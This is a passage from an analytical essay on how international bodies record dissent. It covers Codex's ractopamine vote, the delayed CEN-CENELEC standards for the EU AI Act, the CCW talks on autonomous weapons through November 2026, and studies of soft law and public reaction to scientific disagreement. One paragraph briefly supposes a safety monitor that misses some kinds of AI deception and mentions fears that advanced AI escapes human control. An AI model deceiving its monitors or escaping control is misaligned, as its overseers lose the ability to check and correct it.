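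The EU kept its ban anyway. In October 2012, the Council of the EU (2012), which represents the member governments, regretted that a majority of two votes had decided the matter, and in a similar text it argued that such slim majorities undermine the credibility of Codex standards. In the decade after the vote, no government took the EU to a WTO panel over the drug. The standard gave exporting countries a better legal argument, but they still had to decide whether a case against one of the world's largest markets was worth bringing.

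Both sides thought the science supported them. The USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) counts the ractopamine vote among decisions that affirmed the importance of science. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites a finding by the EU's food safety agency that there was too little data to set a limit.

The EU had not started with that argument. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents American interests there, quotes reports of the earlier meetings. The EU objected in a specialist committee that its laws did not allow drugs of this type for growth promotion. The committee sent the draft on for adoption, noting that the objection was not based on scientific evidence. The EU then told the full commission that it opposed drugs intended only for growth promotion and also had unanswered questions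 about safety. The American account treats the second reason as a pretext. It may have been sincere, since the EU's agency had found the data inadequate. But the EU would have needed a scientific reason whether or not that was its main one, because Codex and the WTO gave little weight to any other kind.

### The European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. These requirements include risk management and human oversight, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. Companies may show compliance another way, but most will probably prefer the standard. Losing an argument over its wording therefore has greater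 consequences than losing an ordinary engineering dispute.

The Commission gave the work to two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. CADE Project's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries attended the committee's meeting in Norway in May 2025. The standards were due that August, but the organisations had already announced that work would continue into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). A presentation to the Council of the EU attributed the delay to several causes, including the technical difficulty, the time it takes to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. It forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so some companies might have had to comply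 with the law before the standards were ready.

CEN and CENELEC responded with several unusual measures. In September 2025 their technical boards stopped JTC 21 from registering proposals not directly linked to the AI Act, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation, describes. In October they went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two main changes:

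- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still comment on these before the public enquiry.
- If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait until the next version.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the departure from the usual process. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

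Skipping the formal vote is probably a more serious change than using a small drafting group. A small drafting group has some of the power of a diplomat who writes a chair's text, but others can still criticise its work before anyone votes on it. Without a formal vote, a national body can no longer reject a draft after seeing how the committee dealt with its comments. ISO and IEC also allow a committee to publish straight after the enquiry, but only if the draft needs no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC can nominally meet that condition by postponing the changes.

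The European Parliament then approved amendments in June 2026 that postponed the legal deadline, according to Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will follow in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

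CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They were evidently still working on them on 27 November, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. The request followed a complaint about how open the committee's work was and what kinds of experts sat on it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act.

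The new deadline weakens the case for skipping the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC gave up that safeguard when the high-risk rules were less than a year away, and lawmakers later gave companies sixteen more months. The standards bodies might still need the time saved by skipping the vote, since the Commission has to assess each standard and companies then have to apply it. But a final vote on any unpublished draft would now disrupt the schedule much less than it seemed likely to in October 2025.

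The Commission also wants to avoid future delays. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and clearer rules for using "common specifications", which it adopts itself, when standards are not ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Experts who delay a standard would then risk officials writing the rules without them, which could encourage them to compromise. But experts who prefer the Commission's likely wording could be encouraged to keep delaying.

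### Disputes about values and catastrophic risk

Standards bodies find it easier to proceed over an objection when everyone accepts roughly the same test of who is right. The engineers arguing over protocols X and Y all wanted computers to exchange data reliably. Disputes about values often have no such test. The five invented states' draft declaration on AI would have made loss of control the "first priority", while Dunmark wanted "a priority". A chair applying rough consensus could answer Corvia's doubts about the forecast with evidence, but could tell Dunmark only that most of the others ranked the risks differently, which would amount to taking a vote.

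The cases of encrypted media and ractopamine suggest that standards bodies set aside objections that are not technical. W3C treated the archivists' concern as outside its scope, though its director agreed with them. The EU's objection to growth drugs had no effect in Codex until the EU also raised doubts about safety. ISO may not count the vote of a member that objects only on moral grounds. These bodies have good reason to insist on technical arguments, because otherwise any member could block a standard by declaring a principle. But the rule also gives members the same incentive that governments have in the IPCC, to present other objections as scientific ones.

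W3C's council, however, has overruled objections to two statements of values, one on privacy and one on ethical principles for the web, which allowed the consortium to publish both. But W3C's members chose to join an organisation devoted to the web, and they probably share more values than governments do. The statements also required members to give up little compared with a binding limit on AI development.

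CEN and CENELEC can leave a comment to the next version because a poor clause in a quality management standard does limited damage before someone corrects it. But if someone objects that a method for containing a dangerous AI system does not work, the first failure might be catastrophic and impossible to correct. A standards body could refuse to publish until it had answered every such objection, however few people supported it. Resnick already recommends something similar for technical flaws, and his rule that a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal seems better suited to AI safety than a two-thirds vote.

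A company could abuse such a rule by predicting disaster to delay a rival's standard. Requiring objectors to give specific reasons would help, particularly if engineers could test them. If an objector claimed that a monitoring tool missed certain kinds of deception, the committee could run the tool on examples and publish the results. It could do much less to resolve a general disagreement about whether advanced AI will escape human control. A committee could give each side a careful written answer and still find that neither had changed its view much, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

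## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

A standards body can publish a standard despite an objection, but the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can adopt a decision only if none of them objects. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. No other UN talks on AI have come as close to a treaty, and diplomats in these talks have used nearly every way of recording disagreement.

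The CCW is a framework convention dating from 1980. Its parties regulate particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, in separate protocols, so they could add one on autonomous weapons without writing a new convention. The CCW also has a consensus rule, which the General Assembly lacks. The Carnegie Council, an American organisation that studies ethics in international affairs, says this rule clearly mattered to governments when they chose the forum.

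### From informal meetings to a rolling text

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raise. Three yearly meetings followed, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus, the first substantial result of the talks. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles were too general to settle much, and the chairs of 2018 and 2019 described the more detailed disagreements in their own summaries.

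In 2021 the group could not agree on a report, so its chair issued a summary instead (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, 2021). That December the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said this mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

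The group adopted a report in May 2023, which concluded that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023). At a meeting in March 2026, a Pakistani delegate recalled that the session had ended with delegates asking each other, at one or two in the morning, whether they could live with each passage, and that they "ended up deleting almost everything" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

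In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group had three years, its first mandate of that length, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a rolling text during the second session of 2024. He later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals, according to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group met formally for thirty days over the three years, and he held many informal consultations between sessions.

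In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and a year later more than seventy took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to reach consensus, because governments disagreed about how to define the weapons and how to keep them under human control.

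### What changed between December and September

The draft of 18 December 2025 looked nearly finished. According to the opening lines of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. The draft had only one pair of brackets, around an opening phrase that limited the definition of an autonomous weapon to the scope of the CCW and the purposes of the document.

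The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but delegates "stopped the clock" that evening, a fiction that lets a conference run past its deadline, and finished in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, listed the main cuts. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch had explained some of the other changes when he presented a revised draft that day.

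| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Loss of life | Mentioned only in a note, which keeps non-lethal uses within the definition | Part of the definition, which covers systems capable of causing it |
| Humanitarian law | Applies "regardless of the technology used" | Applies, but without the reference to technology |
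| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it, with narrow exceptions | Deleted |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law, and humanitarian law in particular | Needed to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
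| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development deleted |
| Limits and effects of a system | States should ensure that those responsible understand them | People must be able to understand how a system is used and its expected effects |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | States "should" conduct them | States "must", according to their own obligations |

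Some of these changes matter more than others. A rule on design applies to engineers before a weapon is built, as well as to the commander who later uses it, who is covered by a rule on use. Narrowing the text to the law of armed conflict leaves out human rights law, which governs what police may do with an armed drone in peacetime. The clause on ethics would have given states a duty to consider more than legality. A government could reasonably object that nobody had defined this duty, but its opponents might have preferred a vague duty to none.

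The change on legal reviews went in the opposite direction. Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", although he read it as applying only to each state's existing duties.

The substance of the one bracketed phrase seems to have survived, while unbracketed wording on ethics, design and manufacture disappeared. In den Bosch later described the adopted definition as one "within the framework of the CCW", which is close to what the phrase provided.

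Human Rights Watch also counted references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. None of those words was in the December draft. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards concerning reliability, so wording of this kind was apparently added after December and removed within two days of that speech. A reader comparing only the December draft with the final report would see neither change.

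### Why unbracketed wording was not safe

The chair, In den Bosch, controlled the drafting, so a phrase without brackets did not necessarily have everyone's support. In January 2026 he held an online meeting to introduce changes that his own team had made to the text, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026). Some of the unbracketed wording was therefore a proposal, much like the unbracketed sentence on private companies in the Council of Europe's first draft on AI.

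Even when delegates accepted wording, their acceptance was conditional. In March, Russia said it needed time to consult several of its ministries on the draft report. The American delegate praised the chair's draft of 3 September but wanted to check that it stated existing law accurately, since the participating governments were party to different treaties. Such objections often come late because lawyers in capitals take a draft seriously only when their governments are about to be held to it.

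At the preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes", which "a few delegations" had brought forward "at last minute". The delegate did not name them, but Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

Austria had still joined the consensus on the weaker report, as had others who had warned against further cuts. On 3 September Brazil called further dilution "untenable", Belgium said that delegates could not erode the text any more, and Switzerland warned that deletions could put the whole package at risk. These governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty in November, and without a report they would have had much less to build on. A government that did not want a treaty had less to lose if the talks ended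 without a report, so it had a stronger position on the last night.

Belgium had foreseen the problem in March. Its delegate wanted to avoid a "deleting through consensus spree" and suggested drafting the report so that delegations could support it as a whole without actively endorsing every word. Pakistan and Austria leaned towards putting the elements in an annex, as with the 2019 principles. Russia wanted the agreed ideas in the report's conclusions, without a separate subsection. The report put the elements in a separate subsection of its conclusions.

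That placement gave the text higher standing but made it harder to keep intact. The group was now presenting the elements as its own conclusions, so each government had good reason to examine every phrase. Delegates could have attached a longer annex with a weaker sentence, such as one that only noted it. That might have preserved more of the December wording, but Russia could then have said it had never agreed to any of it.

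The states that wanted less also made concessions. They accepted a definition and a requirement of human judgement and control, and the group turned down proposals to define autonomous weapons by their intended purpose. The result was also much better than in 2023, when by Pakistan's account almost nothing was left by morning. Austria itself called the common understanding "no minor feat".

### The closing night

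The definition in paragraph 25 was one of the last points in dispute. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted text as describing "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and asked delegates not to narrow it.

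Before the adoption, which took place without a vote, In den Bosch opened a formal meeting and read out "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded". According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depended on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. On that reading, an air defence gun built to shoot down missiles would meet the definition if it could also engage and kill a pilot without its operator's intervention.

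He then explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which some delegations had asked him to clarify. Suppose a commander picks out four armoured vehicles at a crossroads and sends a drone to destroy them. She has chosen the group herself, so the drone might fall outside the definition. If she sends it to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in the valley, the drone selects which ones to attack and falls within the definition.

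The chair read out these understandings as the basis on which everyone had been working, and nobody disputed them when he invited comments. But they are not in the definition, and the group did not negotiate them as a text. A government could quote them in later talks as evidence of what the group meant, and another could reply that it had adopted only paragraph 25.

The meaning of "operating together", a new phrase in the understandings, is also open to argument. In den Bosch told delegates that it meant much the same as the earlier "functionally integrated", but the international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The station is then not functionally integrated with the battery, but the two might well be said to operate together. If so, governments might have to review the legality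 of sensors and software that are not normally called weapons. Sari thinks such questions are likely to return in any future negotiation.

The definition does not cover every military use of AI that worries people. SIPRI observed that the definition in the rolling text would exclude software that recommends targets to a human, such as the software Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording probably excludes it too, as long as a person operating the weapon still intervenes.

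### Türkiye's conditions

Türkiye spoke next. Its delegate had prepared a statement for the moment of adoption but delivered it beforehand, having concluded that there would be no opportunity later. Türkiye would join the consensus "on the clear understanding" that the elements created no new legal obligations and did not prejudge the form of any future instrument. He then set out how Türkiye read particular parts of the text:

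- Wherever the report used "must", it described duties that states already had, and each state was bound only by its own. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims.
- Türkiye did not accept that the paragraphs expressed customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.
- Human judgement and control did not mean constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.
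- Nothing in the report required governments or companies to share source code or training data.

He restated Türkiye's position that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. He asked for the statement to go into the meeting's record and onto the convention's official website, and the chair said this would be done.

This was an explanation of position, and its condition on customary law may be the part most useful to Türkiye. Lawyers sometimes cite a text that governments adopted by consensus as evidence of a general rule. If they cite this one, Türkiye can point to its statement, made before the adoption, that it accepted no such rule.

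A reader of only the final report may not learn of these conditions. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office's list of the group's documents, includes a working paper from Türkiye that may be this statement, but it is separate from the report. The list also includes the chair's summary of the March session. To know what governments had agreed to by September, a reader therefore needs the report, the summary, Türkiye's conditions and the recording of what the chair said about paragraph 25.

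### What "without prejudging its nature" left open

Under the 2023 mandate, the group could write elements of "an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Supporters of a treaty disliked this from the start. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* called the mandate "weak and without ambition".

The formula made agreement easier, because a government could accept wording in a list of elements that it might have disputed in a protocol. On 3 September Portugal's delegate said that the group had more flexibility because it was not negotiating a treaty. France's delegate made a similar point when he told colleagues that he could live with the text.

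But delegates could not completely postpone the question of legal form, because it affected the choice of verbs. The clause on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons began with "States shall refrain". In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", since it implied a treaty. "Should" was also a problem, because some of the duties already existed and the weaker word might dilute them. He had no verb that suited both a treaty and a declaration, so he removed the whole paragraph and left it to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

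The formula also let governments adopt the same report for opposite purposes. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Agence France-Presse, in The Express Tribune, 2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis of a negotiating mandate immediately. Türkiye had ruled that out before adopting them. Russia welcomed the report and hoped the review conference would endorse it, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

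The group did not resolve the dispute in its recommendations. It asked the November review conference to consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty made two proposals before the conference. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also to produce a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans.

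On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Any of these five that was a party to the CCW could still block the mandate the resolution called for.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. By its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had given a count well above the 76 states Human Rights Watch reported in September. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The distinction could matter later, because a government willing to negotiate a protocol may still refuse to join it.

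At least 65 of the 163 states that voted for the General Assembly's resolution were not among the 98 on the campaign's list. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government could vote for it while preferring voluntary guidelines.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over new prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons. The European states differed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states leading the push for a treaty, and Norway had called for "a strong negotiation mandate". Britain had been more guarded in September, asking for a way forward that could "command broad support". In the same month, China had said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

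The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but continued until just before five on Saturday morning. The parties then adopted a mandate for the group to work in 2027 and 2028. Under the mandate, countries are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to the Guardian's report, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes. The parties put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting. According to JURIST, the group will recommend which of the two the parties should adopt.

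Accounts differ on who was mainly responsible for the weaker wording. The Guardian's report emphasised Russia's objections, while a Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* singled out the United States. JURIST named both. The conference held no vote, so there is no record of which governments would have refused "negotiate" if Russia had given way. The closest record is the October vote, which was on a different text.

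### Progress or delay

On Ziegler's page, the Swiss news report called the result a "minimal consensus", and the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward". The ministry had some reason to judge the result favourably, since a Swiss ambassador had presided. It also pointed out that the rules had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

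The case for progress is easiest to see by comparing what the parties have asked for over the years.

| Decision | What the parties asked for | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A discussion of the questions | Not mentioned |
| 2021 | "Possible measures" | Not specified |
| 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument" | Not to be prejudged |
| 2026 | An instrument | To be decided after drafting |

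The verb has hardly changed from 2021, when the parties already used "elaborate, by consensus", but the object of that verb is now much more definite. The group has to produce an instrument, and it can start from elements that every party has accepted.

The majority lost the promise of a draft protocol, but the timetable changed less than the word "delay" suggests. Schialer's proposal also ran to the end of 2028, so the opponents did not gain an extra year over his plan, although the seven states had wanted to finish in 2027. Stop Killer Robots had argued beforehand that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or that specified no outcome, as "a meaningless waste of resources". The parties adopted a mandate that specified no outcome.

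Two more years of talks could therefore end in the same dispute. Any party can refuse to make the agreement binding in 2028 as easily as it refused the word "negotiate" in 2026, and can weaken the draft before then by demanding concessions in return for its consent to each clause. The cuts to the draft in September show how effective this can be. Governments are already using weapons with autonomous functions, so a late agreement may have to deal with systems that armies have bought and rely on.

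The convention's recent history is not encouraging either. The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, while Løvold dates its latest protocol to 2003. Both can be right, because the 2003 protocol mainly covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and the parties last agreed to restrict particular weapons in the mid-1990s.

On balance, the mandate improves on the 2021 one but falls short of what most governments wanted. Whether it counts as real progress depends largely on whether the result is binding, which the parties deliberately left undecided. A binding protocol in 2028 would make the compromise look sensible, while voluntary guidelines would give Russia and the United States roughly what they had asked for at the start.

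### The option of moving to the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons regularly since December 2023, when it passed its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It passed a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

So far most governments have used the UN General Assembly to put pressure on the CCW rather than replace it. A 2025 Assembly resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the October 2026 text called on them to start negotiating. Opponents have distrusted the resolutions from the beginning. According to a record of the General Assembly committee, a delegate complained in 2023 that the first draft was meant to undermine the expert group and move the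 subject elsewhere. Russia repeated in September 2026 that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

The Assembly could adopt a treaty with a large majority, but the five states that voted no in October include some of the main developers of military AI. One of the five, the United States, voted for the 2023 resolution, so its position has hardened while support elsewhere has grown. Campaigners might argue that a treaty without these states could still bind a hundred others and discourage companies from selling to them. It would also have clearer rules than a text that Russia helped to write. But a Ukrainian or Belgian commander facing the army of a state outside the treaty might find those rules hard to accept, which could keep other states from joining.

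The new mandate makes an early move to New York less likely. Governments that agreed in November to two more years in Geneva would have to explain why they were starting rival talks, and some that voted for the October resolution may prefer to see what the CCW produces. Belgium warned before the conference that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but it too agreed to the extension. If one party blocks the result in 2028, the others may at least have a complete draft to take to another forum, whereas in November 2026 they had only a list of elements.

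## Does recorded disagreement help or hinder binding rules?

The parties to the CCW have until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have not yet decided whether it will be binding. Leaving that open may have kept the talks moving, or it may have let Russia and the United States avoid a choice they should have faced. For most texts that come with a recorded disagreement, it is similarly unclear whether leaving the issue unsettled helped the talks or let states avoid a decision.

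The argument that recording dissent helps has three premises:

1. A government will accept a text it dislikes if it can keep its objection on record.
2. Later negotiators start from the accepted text.
3. They narrow the disagreement until every government can accept a binding rule.

The argument that recording dissent hinders also has three:

1. A government with an objection on record can cite it when it refuses a binding rule.
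2. Once there is a text and everyone has kept their position, nobody is under much pressure to settle.
3. The public hears of the disagreement, concludes that the matter is unsettled and supports regulation less.

Both arguments could be right. A recorded dissent might bring a government into an agreement one year and give it an excuse the next. Whether recording dissent helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

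### Do governments build on texts they only half accept?

Governments seem to accept texts more readily when they can record an objection, or at least they often do both. Türkiye joined the consensus on the autonomous weapons report after listing its conditions, and France let a draft convention on bills of exchange pass in 1987 after criticising it. Nobody knows whether either would have blocked the text if it had been unable to record its objections. Russia, however, was not satisfied when the president of the Doha climate conference promised to record its objection. Accepting a report also commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does, so the evidence that recording objections makes governments readier to accept a text is stronger for voluntary texts than for binding ones.

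The claim that later negotiators start from the accepted text is part of an older debate among lawyers and political scientists about "soft law", texts that states agree on but are not legally bound by. The best-known success is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Governments then spent eighteen years turning its contents into two treaties, which took another ten years to enter into force. The Soviet Union ratified both in 1973, but Saudi Arabia has joined neither.

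Rules on trade in hazardous chemicals took less time. In 1989 governments started a voluntary procedure for asking importing countries whether they would accept certain dangerous chemicals, and in 1998 they made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention. By then officials had run the procedure for nine years and knew roughly what it would cost.

Forest negotiations are the standard counterexample. Governments could not agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio conference, so they adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. They adopted another voluntary text fifteen years later, and there is still no global treaty on forests.

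Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international institutions, argued in 2000 that soft law makes it easier for governments to learn about a problem and can lead to stricter rules, though governments often prefer it for its own sake. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack replied in 2010 that soft law works best in this way when powerful states want broadly the same thing. When those states disagree about how to share the benefits and burdens, they may use a voluntary text to weaken a binding rule they dislike.

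Shaffer and Pollack's condition fits the examples fairly well. Exporters and importers of chemicals mostly agreed on what the procedure was for, while countries with large forests did not want others to control how those forests were used. Governments may be closer to the chemicals case on a narrow AI subject, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make weapons. But the American votes and speeches at the UN in 2026 on who should govern AI in general look much more like the dispute over forests.

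There is less evidence that negotiators narrow a disagreement once it is written down. The autonomous weapons group did move from discussing questions to agreeing on a definition, but by September 2026 the definition had not brought Türkiye and Austria any closer on a binding treaty. In the cyber talks, governments lost wording they had once agreed on. Negotiators seem better at agreeing on what a rule would say than on whether it should be binding.

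### Excuses, pressure and the right to vote

Governments cite missing or qualified approval when they want to distance themselves from a text. The opponents of the UN environment report did so in 2025, after blocking its summary themselves. But they had the same reasons to oppose the report before their opposition was recorded. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 without a footnote to cite. A recorded dissent probably makes refusal more convenient, but it is hard to find a case in which it caused the refusal.

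A detailed record may also make refusal harder. If a government lists four objections and the others resolve all four, it has to accept the result or publicly raise a new objection. Australia did not specify its objections in its note on the agriculture assessment, so it faced no such choice.

Recording dissent can relieve the pressure to compromise, depending on what would happen without the record. If the body can vote, a minority that refuses to compromise may lose outright, and letting it record a dissent instead removes a reason to settle. A minority in a body that needs consensus is under little pressure to begin with, because the alternative is often no text at all. Naming the dissenters can also push them to compromise. The threat of a footnote reportedly made Saudi Arabia give way at the IPCC in 2018.

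Research on decision rules might help here, but it mostly addresses a slightly different question. The usual view is that majority voting produces decisions faster, while unanimity protects states from exploitation and so makes them more willing to join. But a text that every state must accept may require very little of them. For example, George Downs and two colleagues argued in 1996 that the plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping.

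*The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* uses a computer model of twelve world regions to compare rules for climate coalitions. Coalitions did better in both economic welfare and environmental results when members could control who joined, and better still when they decided this unanimously instead of by majority. This is some evidence that a veto need not be harmful. But the vetoes in the model concern who may join a coalition, whereas Russia and the United States used theirs on the wording of a mandate.

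Laboratory experiments could come closer to a real negotiation. *Voting in International Environmental Agreements* reports one that compared unanimity with simple and qualified majorities. According to the paper, most earlier experiments left out the negotiating. Once players joined an agreement, researchers told them to cut pollution by the best amount for the group, so they never had to argue about how much to cut. The paper also notes that a treaty can achieve more by asking for less than the ideal if this attracts enough extra members. The Council of Europe's negotiators asked for less in the hope of attracting more members when they let each government choose how to regulate AI companies.

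Comparing real treaties is also difficult because governments choose the decision rule knowing what they are about to negotiate. Grist reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected in 1991 to letting two-thirds of the parties decide climate questions as a last resort. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* recounts that a small group started to question the voting rule in the plastics talks just as countries gathered to negotiate the text. Governments that expect to lose votes try to prevent voting, so consensus bodies end up with many of the hardest subjects. If these bodies produce fewer strong treaties, the consensus rule may be only part of the reason.

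Recommending majority voting may not be much use. Vihma argues in *Climate of Consensus* that it is not politically viable in the climate talks, although it could be useful on a limited set of issues. He expects more from improving how the parties already make decisions.

### What dissent does to public support

Researchers have tested the premise about public opinion much more directly than the others, because they can randomly assign who reads about a scientific disagreement.

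In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) report the result most useful to critics of recorded dissent. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume near-complete agreement unless told otherwise, and that a growing consensus will not raise support until almost no sceptics speak out. If that were true of AI, a note from two or three dissenting scientists could reduce public support for regulation as much as a real split would.

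Later work suggests that the effect exists but is small. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested how 2,247 Americans responded when the science on climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food or hazards from machinery was described as uncertain. These descriptions usually made no significant difference, but mentioning disagreement had small negative effects for climate change only.

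The following year the same researchers published *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), which covered 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. Most of the negative effects they found came from experiments about disagreement. Disagreement did not have a positive effect on participants overall in any of the experiments, while giving a range or a probability never had a negative effect.

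Their review's description of Aklin and Urpelainen's work is also hard to reconcile with the original summary. The review refers to two experiments with 3,331 people, in which greater agreement among experts raised support only among people who already trusted scientists and lowered it among those who did not. The sample sizes differ too much for both descriptions to refer to the same data, so the 2014 result is a weak basis for any claim about who reacts to dissent.

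*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combines the results of 43 articles and gives the best estimate of the size of the effect. Disagreement made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations. If 70 percent of people supported a rule on AI and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of this size would leave about 66 percent in favour. That could decide a close referendum but would rarely change what a government does.

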